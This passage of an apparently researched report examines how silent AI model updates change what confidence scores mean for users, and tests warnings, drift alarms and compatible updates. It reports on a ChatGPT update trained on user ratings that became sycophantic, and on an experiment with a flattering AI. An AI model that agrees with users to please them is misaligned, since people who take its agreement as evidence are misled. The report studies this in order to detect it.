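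Few users are likely to have known what to expect. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update, which it considered subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Neowin, however, writes that the company announced it as an improvement in the model's intelligence and personality. Users who saw that announcement had even less reason to be cautious.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its benchmark results were good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. That group liked the new model, and OpenAI released it.

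The A/B test probably failed because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks can favour agreeable answers. In Lu and Yin's experiments, people who never saw outcomes relied more on a model that agreed with them. So someone who took ChatGPT's agreement as a sign that she was right could also have trusted it more just when its agreement had become less informative. OpenAI's accounts don't show whether this happened, because they report what users liked, not how much they relied on the answers.

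### Overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took much longer to trace the causes of two periods of complaints. It explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which concerns its programming assistant.

| What went wrong | Began | Repaired | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September | 17 September |
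| Stray characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 17 September |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 17 September |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning after a break | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 23 April |
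| An instruction to write less made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 23 April |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. IsDown (2025), which copies companies' status reports, has a 9 September notice stating that Anthropic had opened an incident the week before. Anthropic therefore opened the incident about a month after the first complaints. *Model output quality* (2025), published by Anthropic, reports that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

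Some of the early complaints may have had nothing to do with the fault. At first, only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If those servers answered correctly 60% of the time and all others 90%, overall accuracy would have fallen by about a quarter of a percentage point, and an ideal observer would need more than 90,000 outcomes to detect the drop. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. With the same accuracy rates, overall accuracy would have fallen by about five points, which an ideal observer could detect from roughly 250 outcomes.

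The bad answers were clustered, not spread evenly as this arithmetic assumes. Once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange usually went there too. Some users could therefore get a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so Anthropic received contradictory reports and at first could not tell them from the ordinary variation in users' feedback. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

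Anthropic's own benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

The fault that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers was the easiest for users to recognise, and Anthropic reversed it after eight days. The misrouting lasted 30 days before the first repair. The character fault may have been fixed sooner partly because it was easier to see, but the misrouting also affected very few requests for most of the month.

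In 2026, the changes were to the product around the model. The first made Claude Code reason less by default, and the tool displayed a message explaining why. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then added notices at start-up and a visible control for the setting, yet most users kept the lower default. Anthropic doesn't report whether they were content with it or ignored the notices.

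The later changes had passed the company's checks. Reviewers and automated tests missed the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, and when staff tried to reproduce it, an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. The company tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and found no harm, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. If that means the score fell from 90% to 87%, an ideal observer would need about 650 outcomes to detect the change, and the instruction was in place for only four days.

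Users at least noticed that something was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that their descriptions of the problem varied widely with when they used the product and which features they relied on. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". It also quotes a user who welcomed Anthropic's explanation but remained distrustful. If the repairs worked, that user's distrust was stale, but a single comment can't show how common or lasting such distrust was.

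### Mistaken complaints and mistaken explanations

Users can correctly notice that a product has become worse but misidentify the reason. In the 2026 case, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves were not to blame (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had confirmed early on that its API, through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its model is the same while the people who complain are getting worse answers.

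No published record appears to pair a wave of complaints about a decline with good evidence that nothing had changed. Developers have little reason to write up in detail an investigation that found no fault, so the lack of records does not mean that mistaken complaints are rare. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, people reported a change in 62% of the comparisons where the model had stayed the same, though they were answering a direct question rather than complaining unprompted.

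Both of Anthropic's accounts suggest that some complaints arrive all the time. Like the observer who runs a cumulative-sum test, a developer watching for a rise in complaints therefore has to balance delay against false alarms, and Anthropic waited several weeks in August 2025.

### Testing a service from outside

Researchers have developed ways to check, without relying on users' impressions or the developer's word, whether a service still runs the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) defines the task as a comparison of two samples, and *DiFR* (2025) describes the method. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same word or character in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources, by more than chance would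 produce, the service is probably running a different model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester ranks that answer among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. The test works only for models whose weights are public, and a dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

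*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model when the service reveals the model's probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, so the researchers compared averages over successive sets of 24 replies and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training.

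The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

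*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the words of the reply. The researchers looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words then disappears from the replies. In 23 days, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

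OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their accounts after public complaints, so the accounts over-represent changes that people noticed. Outside testing can find changes that people missed, and its results suggest that a user of such services may well encounter an unexplained change within a year or two. Nobody has reported how many of the suspected changes users noticed, so the share that escapes attention is unknown.

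The tests can also be wrong. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that model equality testing usually failed to detect compressed versions of smaller models and could report a difference when two providers ran the same model on different software. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial, because the displayed words changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Such monitoring would probably have missed some of the faults in Claude too. The changes to Claude Code in 2026 did not affect the API. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a tester who sent one request an hour would have encountered the fault about once every five days.

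Even a correct alarm shows only that a model's output has changed. The same alarm can follow a single training step that leaves accuracy unchanged at every confidence level, or a change after which answers given at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to ask questions with known answers and record the model's confidence in each answer. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project called DailyBench that repeatedly tested five models on a set of benchmark questions, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Checking one score could take fewer questions than a broad benchmark, since an ideal observer needs an average of 68 answers given at 90% confidence to detect that their accuracy has fallen to 80%. A tester with an answer key can check all 68 at once, whereas the clinician who learns two outcomes a day would need 34 working days.

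## Experiments on warnings and other signals to users

When a supplier or hospital discovers that a model's scores have changed meaning, it can tell users so that they don't have to work it out from their own cases. The warning helps only if users adjust their trust in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. Researchers have tested a few kinds of message, nearly always on people new to the system. The results therefore show whether people can use a warning, but not whether a warning can correct what users have learned about the scores over months.

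| Signal | What the user learns | What the sender needs | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that scores are too high or too low | the direction of the error, perhaps its size | recent outcomes | yes, with newcomers |
| Update notice or version label | that earlier experience may no longer apply | a list of releases | few, mostly of trust |
| Recent track record for each score | how often answers with that score were right lately | outcomes sorted by score | apparently none |
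| Drift alarm | that cases or scores look different from before | earlier cases or scores | apparently none of its effect on reliance |
| Flag on an unfamiliar case | that the case is unlike the training data | the training data | yes, with numerical predictions |

### Telling users that the scores are off

The most direct test consists of two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants said whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their own answer. People working alone were right on 65.1% of such photographs, and the AI was right on 70% in every group. The AI's average confidence was 60% in one group (underconfident), 70% in another (calibrated on average) and 80% in the third (overconfident).

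Everyone practised on ten photographs, answered questions about their trust in the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs without learning which answers were right. In the first experiment, they got no feedback during practice either. In the second, they got what the researchers call trust calibration support. Before practising, they read a statement that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a numerical example. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood it. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

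Without support, participants mostly assumed that the scores were sound. Their trust in the AI's answers was about the same in all three groups, between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. But the overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to pass over more right answers.

With support, most people recognised the problem, including 76% of those who used the underconfident AI. The table shows what they then did on the 30 photographs.

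| AI, with support | Share of its wrong answers that participants switched to | Share of its right answers that they switched to | Gain over their first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

The values in the middle column are so low because participants had already given many of the right answers themselves. Among people with the overconfident AI, support reduced switching to wrong answers, but it also reduced switching to right answers, from 27% to 20%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy did not differ reliably from the gain without support. Participants with support recognized the fault better but used the AI too little.

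The underconfident AI gives the clearest evidence of this. Its users had read that it was right more often than its scores suggested, so they should have raised their baseline trust b in the learned mapping and accepted more of its answers. Yet support did not reliably change how many right answers they passed over, and they passed over more than users of the calibrated AI did.

Participants also trusted the answers of both miscalibrated AIs less than those of the calibrated one, although all three were equally accurate. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. Stanciu and Fiser's participants likewise discounted an underconfident human adviser.

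The wording of the statement about the overconfident AI may have contributed to users' distrust of it. The statement's example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would have expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, less often than people working alone. This can't explain the underconfident group's behaviour, because the example in their statement exaggerated how much better the AI was than its scores.

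The support also combined a statement with feedback, so the experiments cannot show which of the two had the effect. The researchers recruited different people for the second experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive support. With 42 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a change of up to about three points in the accuracy gain.

A more useful message might tell users what a score now means, such as "answers scored 90% have recently been right 75% of the time", and add that the answers are as accurate as before. The researchers recommend separating trust in the scores from trust in the answers, but they did not test a message that does this.

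### Hiding doubtful scores and adding general warnings

A supplier that no longer knows what its scores mean could hide them until it has checked, but users would lose whatever information the scores still contain. A less drastic option is to replace high and low scores with a neutral label. Some evidence comes from the five logic puzzles on which Fregosi and colleagues labelled the AI's confidence as medium. Among participants who had the right answer and received wrong advice, about 7% gave up their answer when the label was medium, compared with 32% when it was high. Among those who had a wrong answer and received right advice, about 41% accepted the advice when the label was medium, compared with 65% when it was high.

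The medium label thus prevented most of the harm from wrong advice and kept more than half of the benefit from right advice. However, the medium and high labels appeared on different puzzles, and five puzzles are too few to rule out that the wrong advice was less tempting on the puzzles labeled medium.

General warnings seem to have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three. The mildest label disclosed only that the system was an AI, and it had no detectable effect. The second disclosed that the AI was sycophantic, and the third also described the impact of sycophancy.

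Both stronger labels slightly lowered trust in the AI's performance, by about 0.11 standard deviations. About 53% of the time, a person who had seen the label would give a lower rating than a person who had not. People also said they were less likely to return to the AI. But the labels had little effect on how much its advice influenced them, and none on how understood and cared for they felt.

In the experiments with city photographs, by contrast, participants changed how often they followed the AI. This may be because they had practised with it and learned which of their answers were right, whereas a label alone gives people no experience of the problem. The tasks were too different to confirm this.

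### Update notices and version labels

A supplier can announce an update without knowing its effects. Amershi, Weld and Vorvoreanu (2019) advise designers to give such notices in *Guidelines Human AI Interaction*. Microsoft (2019) printed the guideline on a set of cards as "inform the user when the AI system adds or updates its capabilities". A poster by Microsoft (2019) also advises designers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system.

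The word "capabilities" doesn't clearly cover a change in what confidence scores mean. If a new model answers the same questions on the same screen but its scores mean something different, a designer could reasonably think that nothing had been added and that users didn't need to be told.

In theory, even a notice without details helps users detect a change sooner. If it raises an ideal observer's estimate of the chance of a change from one in a hundred to one in two, the observer needs about 10 outcomes instead of 24 to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, and about 68 instead of 170 to detect a fall to 80%. The clinician who learns two useful outcomes a day would detect the fall seven working days sooner in the first case and about ten weeks sooner in the second.

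The benefit shrinks if the supplier announces many harmless updates. If only one announced update in ten lowers the accuracy of the 90% answers, the observer should put the chance of a change at 10% after a notice, and needs about 17 outcomes to detect the larger fall.

How real users respond is less clear. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Pareek and colleagues found that just telling people a model had been updated can help restore trust after failures, while Zhang and colleagues found that users often keep their trust when an update makes performance worse. If both results hold generally, a notice like this would help users who still distrust a model after its fault has been fixed. It would do little for users who still trust a model that has become worse, and could even increase their trust, since people tend to assume that updates are improvements.

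Wang and Yin's experiments on changed explanations cannot settle this, because all of their participants saw the same update message. A proper test would show the message to only some users and vary whether the model improved, got worse or stayed the same. No published experiment appears to have measured reliance in this way. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) compared how people perceived products that applied or violated each design guideline, but the experiment with warning labels showed that perceptions are a poor substitute for reliance.

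A notice also leaves users to work out what has changed, and the regular users in the diary study by Mohanty and colleagues disagreed about this.

A version label shown beside every answer helps a user keep her experience with each version separate and lets her find out that the model has changed even if she missed the announcement. She still has to notice a small change in the version number and remember which version made which mistakes, though software can do both for her.

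### A recent track record for each score

A display could spare users from keeping count by showing how often recent answers with the same confidence score were right. Beside a confidence of 90%, for example, it might say "14 of the last 20 answers with this score were right". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes something similar, giving people details of how an AI performs on different subgroups of cases. No experiment appears to have tested a display that groups recent outcomes by confidence score.

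The main difficulty is the small number of cases. If an aid gets 14 of 20 answers right, its observed accuracy is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. An aid that was still right 90% of the time would do this badly in only about 1% of such samples, so the user has good reason to think that the score has changed meaning, but she can't tell by how much. If she is right 70% of the time herself, the aid could be more or less accurate than she is, so she can't tell whether to follow it.

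An estimate accurate to within about five percentage points would require about 320 cases. The clinician would need about eight months to collect them, and the supplier might replace the model again before then. Grouping neighbouring scores, such as all those from 80% to 100%, would provide enough cases sooner but would hide a change that affected only the highest scores.

The designer also has to decide how far back the record should go. If it covers the last 100 outcomes at a given confidence score, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the display will still show about 84% after 20 new outcomes. A record of only the last 20 would show about 60%, but it would also vary much more when accuracy had not changed. If a screen shows five such records, and each has a 5% probability of looking wrong by accident, at least one will look wrong about 23% of the time.

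Starting a new record with each version of the model keeps out outcomes from earlier versions, but it does not remove outcomes that are outdated because patients or treatment have gradually changed. The new record is also empty right after an update, when users most need it. A hospital can fill it in advance by running the new model on stored cases with known outcomes, as the teams that compared tuberculosis programs did.

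A track record can also mislead if the hospital learns of mistakes more often than right answers. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 answers scored 90%. The hospital learns of five of the ten mistakes, because those patients return, but only nine of the 90 right answers. The screen then shows an accuracy of 64% (9 of 14), even though the 90% score is accurate. To avoid this, someone has to check the outcomes of a random sample of cases.

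Some evidence suggests that people would use such figures. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments in which laypeople's trust depended on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, an accuracy figure displaced the misleading impression people had formed from agreement with the model. But these figures described the model as a whole, and a user who sees five separate figures may ignore them or react to chance differences between them.

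It is also unclear whether to show the uncertainty in the figures. *Missing Pieces* (2024) examined how gig drivers used a tool that displayed estimates of their earnings in different ways. The researchers expected ranges to lower trust and reliance, but the effects differed between ways of showing uncertainty. Drivers' trust ratings also had no significant effect on how much they relied on the tool. The tool estimated earnings rather than the probability of being right, but the result suggests that general principles may not predict how users will read an interval.

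### Drift alarms

When outcomes arrive late or never, a supplier can compare recent cases with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents one method, using an ensemble of classifiers that can decline to answer. If they decline more often on new cases than on familiar ones, the cases have probably changed.

The same work points out that, without outcome data, all such methods can identify only one kind of distribution shift, a shift in the inputs. They cannot detect a change in what those inputs mean for the patient.

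Inputs can also shift without affecting calibration. If an aid's scores are well calibrated for both children and adults, an alarm that monitors patients' ages will go off when the hospital opens a children's ward, even though the scores still mean the same thing. Conversely, the model for severe thirst after operations became badly miscalibrated although none of its inputs had changed significantly, so an alarm monitoring those inputs would probably not have gone off.

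An input alarm will also miss a silent update, because the patients are the same and only the model has changed. An alarm that monitors the scores can detect many of these updates. Suppose the old model gave a score of 90% to one answer in five and the new one gives it to two in five. An ideal observer who knew what to look for would need about 29 cases to detect this, which is less than a day's work for a clinician who reads 40 X-rays a day. But without knowing whether the extra 90% answers were right, the observer could not tell whether the new model had become overconfident or better at the task.

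A monitor needs outcomes to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a measure such as accuracy or calibration has become significantly worse than it was on the training data. In the researchers' tests, the method distinguished harmful shifts from benign ones well. Like the cumulative-sum test, it can use outcomes efficiently but still requires them. It can work with outcomes that arrive late, but the alarm is then late too.

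Harmful changes are rare, so most alarms will be false unless the monitor very rarely raises an alarm when nothing harmful has happened. Suppose a hospital runs a weekly check that catches 90% of harmful changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. If there is one harmful change a year, the hospital can expect 0.9 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones a year, so nearly three in four alarms will be false.

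No study appears to have measured how repeated false drift alarms affect users of confidence scores. Research on how people use aids suggests two risks. People learn how reliable an aid is from outcomes, so they could also learn that alarms are usually false and ignore a real one. Until then, they may distrust an aid that has not changed. In the experiments with city photographs, even an accurate statement that the AI was overconfident made people reject correct answers. A false alarm could do the same, with no offsetting benefit.

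Both risks are smaller if alarms go first to a committee like the one Finlayson and colleagues recommend. Its members can check a sample of recent outcomes and tell clinicians only about changes that affect how they should use the scores. This check delays the warning, but clinicians can act on it when it arrives.

### Flags on unfamiliar cases

An alarm concerns a whole population of cases, whereas a flag concerns one case and can appear on the screen while the user is deciding. There is evidence that people need such flags. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on them.

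*Warnings and Endorsements* describes three experiments in which participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. The ideal adjustment was larger for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, but people who saw a mixture of the two adjusted them too similarly. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case's values were outliers relative to the training data. The warning reduced their distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. A message endorsing familiar cases reduced it by 28%, and the two messages together reduced it by 49%. If the participants started out as far off as those in the first experiment, the two messages together left them 24% to 41% worse than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages still worked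 when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data.

This is the best evidence that any of these signals improves decisions. The flag probably helped in part because it varied from case to case, so participants could adjust more on some cases than on others. A statement that an AI is overconfident applies to every answer, so it does not help users decide which ones to doubt. The endorsements may also have kept users from distrusting the AI on cases it could handle.

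The messages taught participants where to adjust a number more, not what a score of 90% means. A combined display might show the usual score on familiar cases and a lower score or none on unfamiliar ones. The flag also depends on how "unfamiliar" is defined. For a table of numbers, software can compare each value with the range in the training data, but an unusual combination of ordinary values will pass that check. Images and sounds need more elaborate detectors. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) studied these in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, on models for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease.

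*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* examines a related arrangement for content moderation, in which people decide in advance which kinds of cases the AI will handle alone. They have to identify the kinds on which it is trustworthy, and the researchers expected this to be harder with unfamiliar data. These rules can also become outdated. If an update changes the model's accuracy on some of the delegated cases, the AI will still handle them alone, with nobody checking the individual answers.

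### What providers have to tell users

In the United States, makers of medical devices can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the modifications it describes without a new submission for each. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

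The plan goes to the regulator, not the clinician, so the relevant part for users is the labelling. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also sets out which labelling obligations apply. An update that changed the meaning of a score could still pass an assessment based on average accuracy. To warn users of such a change, the maker would have to compare the old and new versions at each score and publish the result.

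Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's accuracy, information for interpreting its output where applicable, and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

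These instructions are addressed to the organisation that deploys the system. Even if a supplier fully describes an update to a hospital, the clinician who signs off the 90% readings might not hear of it unless the hospital passes the information on.

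## Keeping updates compatible with what users have learned

A supplier can try to build a new model so that what users believe about the old one stays true of the new one, instead of warning them to change their beliefs. It can keep the new model right on the cases the old one got right, or keep the meaning of each score the same. Most of the research is about where a model makes errors, with only a little about its scores.

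### Updates that add no new errors

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *compatible update*, in which the new model stays right on the cases where users had learned to trust the old one. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a model that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts its predictions.

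Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as a share:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

To test whether it matters, they hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin. For each of 150 objects, Marvin suggested whether the object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right suggestion and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned them nothing. The true answers were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects, but Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong on all blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its suggestions would break even, and players could earn money only by learning the pattern.

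After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in three groups. In one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. In another, it narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. In the third, the update was incompatible with what players had learned, because Marvin began to make errors on objects it used to get right. Compatible updates raised players' earnings. Players with the incompatible update earned less than players whose AI was never updated, even though the updated AI was five points more accurate. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to players having to relearn the pattern of errors.

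The payoffs explain how a better AI can do so much harm. A player who knows the original pattern perfectly accepts 80 suggestions in 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin's 15 errors all fall on objects that she used to trust. If she keeps her old habits, she accepts 65 right suggestions and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents, even though the update has a compatibility of 81%. The heavy penalty for mistakes causes much of the loss, but even if a mistake cost only 4 cents, her earnings would fall from $3.20 to $2.00.

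Marvin gave no confidence scores, so the experiment concerns where a model errs, not what its scores mean. A new model that gives the same answers as the old one but different scores is 100% compatible, even though everything users had learned about the scores may be wrong. The experiment is still one of the closest to a stale mapping, because players learned something true about an AI from feedback and then had to replace that knowledge.

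### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for three prediction tasks and two types of model, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Task | Type of model | AUC, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% |
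| Credit risk | logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% |
| Death in hospital | logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

The 40% compatibility score is suspiciously low. If the old model was right on 80% of patients, the new model could be right on at most 52%, which is hard to reconcile with its higher AUC. The score is based on yes-or-no answers, so it depends on the risk cut-off between yes and no. A badly chosen cut-off may partly explain the low score.

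To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = L + λ · D

L is the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. D equals L on the cases the old model got right and zero on the others. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. By raising λ, a developer can usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduce accuracy much more.

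The penalty has a side effect on confidence scores. Suppose that for some kind of case the answer is "yes" with probability p, and the old model always says yes. Whenever the answer is yes, the old model was right, so the loss counts 1 + λ times. If the new model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

−(1 + λ) · p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

which is smallest when

q/(1 − q) = (1 + λ) · p/(1 − p)

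When λ is 1, an answer that is right 70% of the time gets a score of 82% if the old model gave the same answer and 54% if it gave the opposite answer. No single correction applied to all scores can undo this difference. These figures come from the formula for a model flexible enough to fit every kind of case, and real models may show the difference less clearly.

Bansal and colleagues also tried penalizing the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities, which should do more to preserve what the scores mean. But this penalty trains the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes, so they tested a stricter version that applies only where the old model was right.

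### Later measures of compatibility

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) adds a second measure, the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made. Suppose the old model is wrong on 20 cases in 100 and the new one on only two, both of which the old model got right. The new model is still right on 78 of the 80 cases the old one got right, so compatibility by the first measure is about 98%. By the second measure it is zero, because both mistakes are new and will surprise users.

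For language models, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, also count cases where a wrong answer changes to a different wrong answer, since users may have found ways to cope with the old mistake. For summaries and other free text, which can't simply be marked right or wrong, they compare how closely each version's text matches a reference text. To reduce *negative flips*, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, they train a small set of additional weights. The model in training is trained to match the new model where it already predicts the right next word, and the old model elsewhere. This removed up to 40% of negative flips, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. The measures compare answers and texts, so a model could do well on all of them even if its confidence changed.

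A developer who cannot retrain the new model might try to catch its new errors as they happen. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among the questions in a multiple-choice set that the old model had got right, the new model was less confident on a negative flip than on an answer that stayed right in 82% to 85% of comparisons. But once the model is in use, a developer doesn't know which questions the old model got right. Over all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, presumably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both models get wrong.

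Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a set of 164 programming problems. Such a fallback also shows users scores from two models without telling them which model produced each score, so 90% may mean different things on different questions.

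One measure does use the scores themselves. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) compares every patient who died in hospital with every patient who did not. Among the pairs the old model ranked correctly, it measures the share that the new model also ranks correctly. This measure needs no cut-off, so it suits doctors who use risk scores to decide whom to see first.

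The researchers used records of 8,577 intensive-care patients and repeated the experiment 40 times. Adding a penalty for pairs that the new model put in the wrong order raised compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966. The AUC fell by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.011, so the penalty may or may not have reduced accuracy. No clinicians took part, so it is also hard to say how much a 0.019 gain in compatibility would matter to a doctor.

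Rank-based compatibility depends only on the order of the scores. If a new version halved every score, its compatibility would be perfect, but a doctor who had learned what a 40% risk meant would misjudge every patient's risk. A measure of compatibility with what users have learned would have to compare the new accuracy at each score, g(c), with the old accuracy, f(c), and none of these measures does.

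### Holding a score's meaning fixed

Retraining can unintentionally change what a model's scores mean. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose score of 0.02 may mean something different after retraining. To address this, the paper proposes reporting each score's rank among the scores the same model gave in a recent test period. A value of 0.90 then always means "higher than 90% of recent scores", but users can't tell from it how likely the event is.

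*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for programs that detect attacks. These programs need frequent retraining because attackers keep changing their methods, and retraining tends to disrupt other software that relies on the scores. The method ties every score to a false-positive rate. A score of 0.5 always means that one harmless item in 1,000 scores at least that high, 0.3 means one in 100, and 0.7 means one in 10,000. For each release, the developer runs the new model on harmless items, finds the raw score that one in 1,000 of them reaches, and relabels it 0.5.

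This requires many harmless items but no examples of attacks, which are scarce. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, the developer needs about 4/(r² · p) harmless items. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000. In a test on credit-card transactions, 0.1005% of the legitimate ones scored 0.5 or more, almost exactly the intended 0.1%. But the test used a single detector, so it did not follow the scores through an actual retraining.

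The probability that a flagged transaction is fraudulent can change even when the detector's false-positive rate stays the same. In Berlin's test, 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and the detector caught 83% of them at a score of 0.5. About 59% of the transactions it flagged were therefore fraudulent. If fraud became five times rarer, that share would fall to about 22%, even with the same false-positive rate at 0.5.

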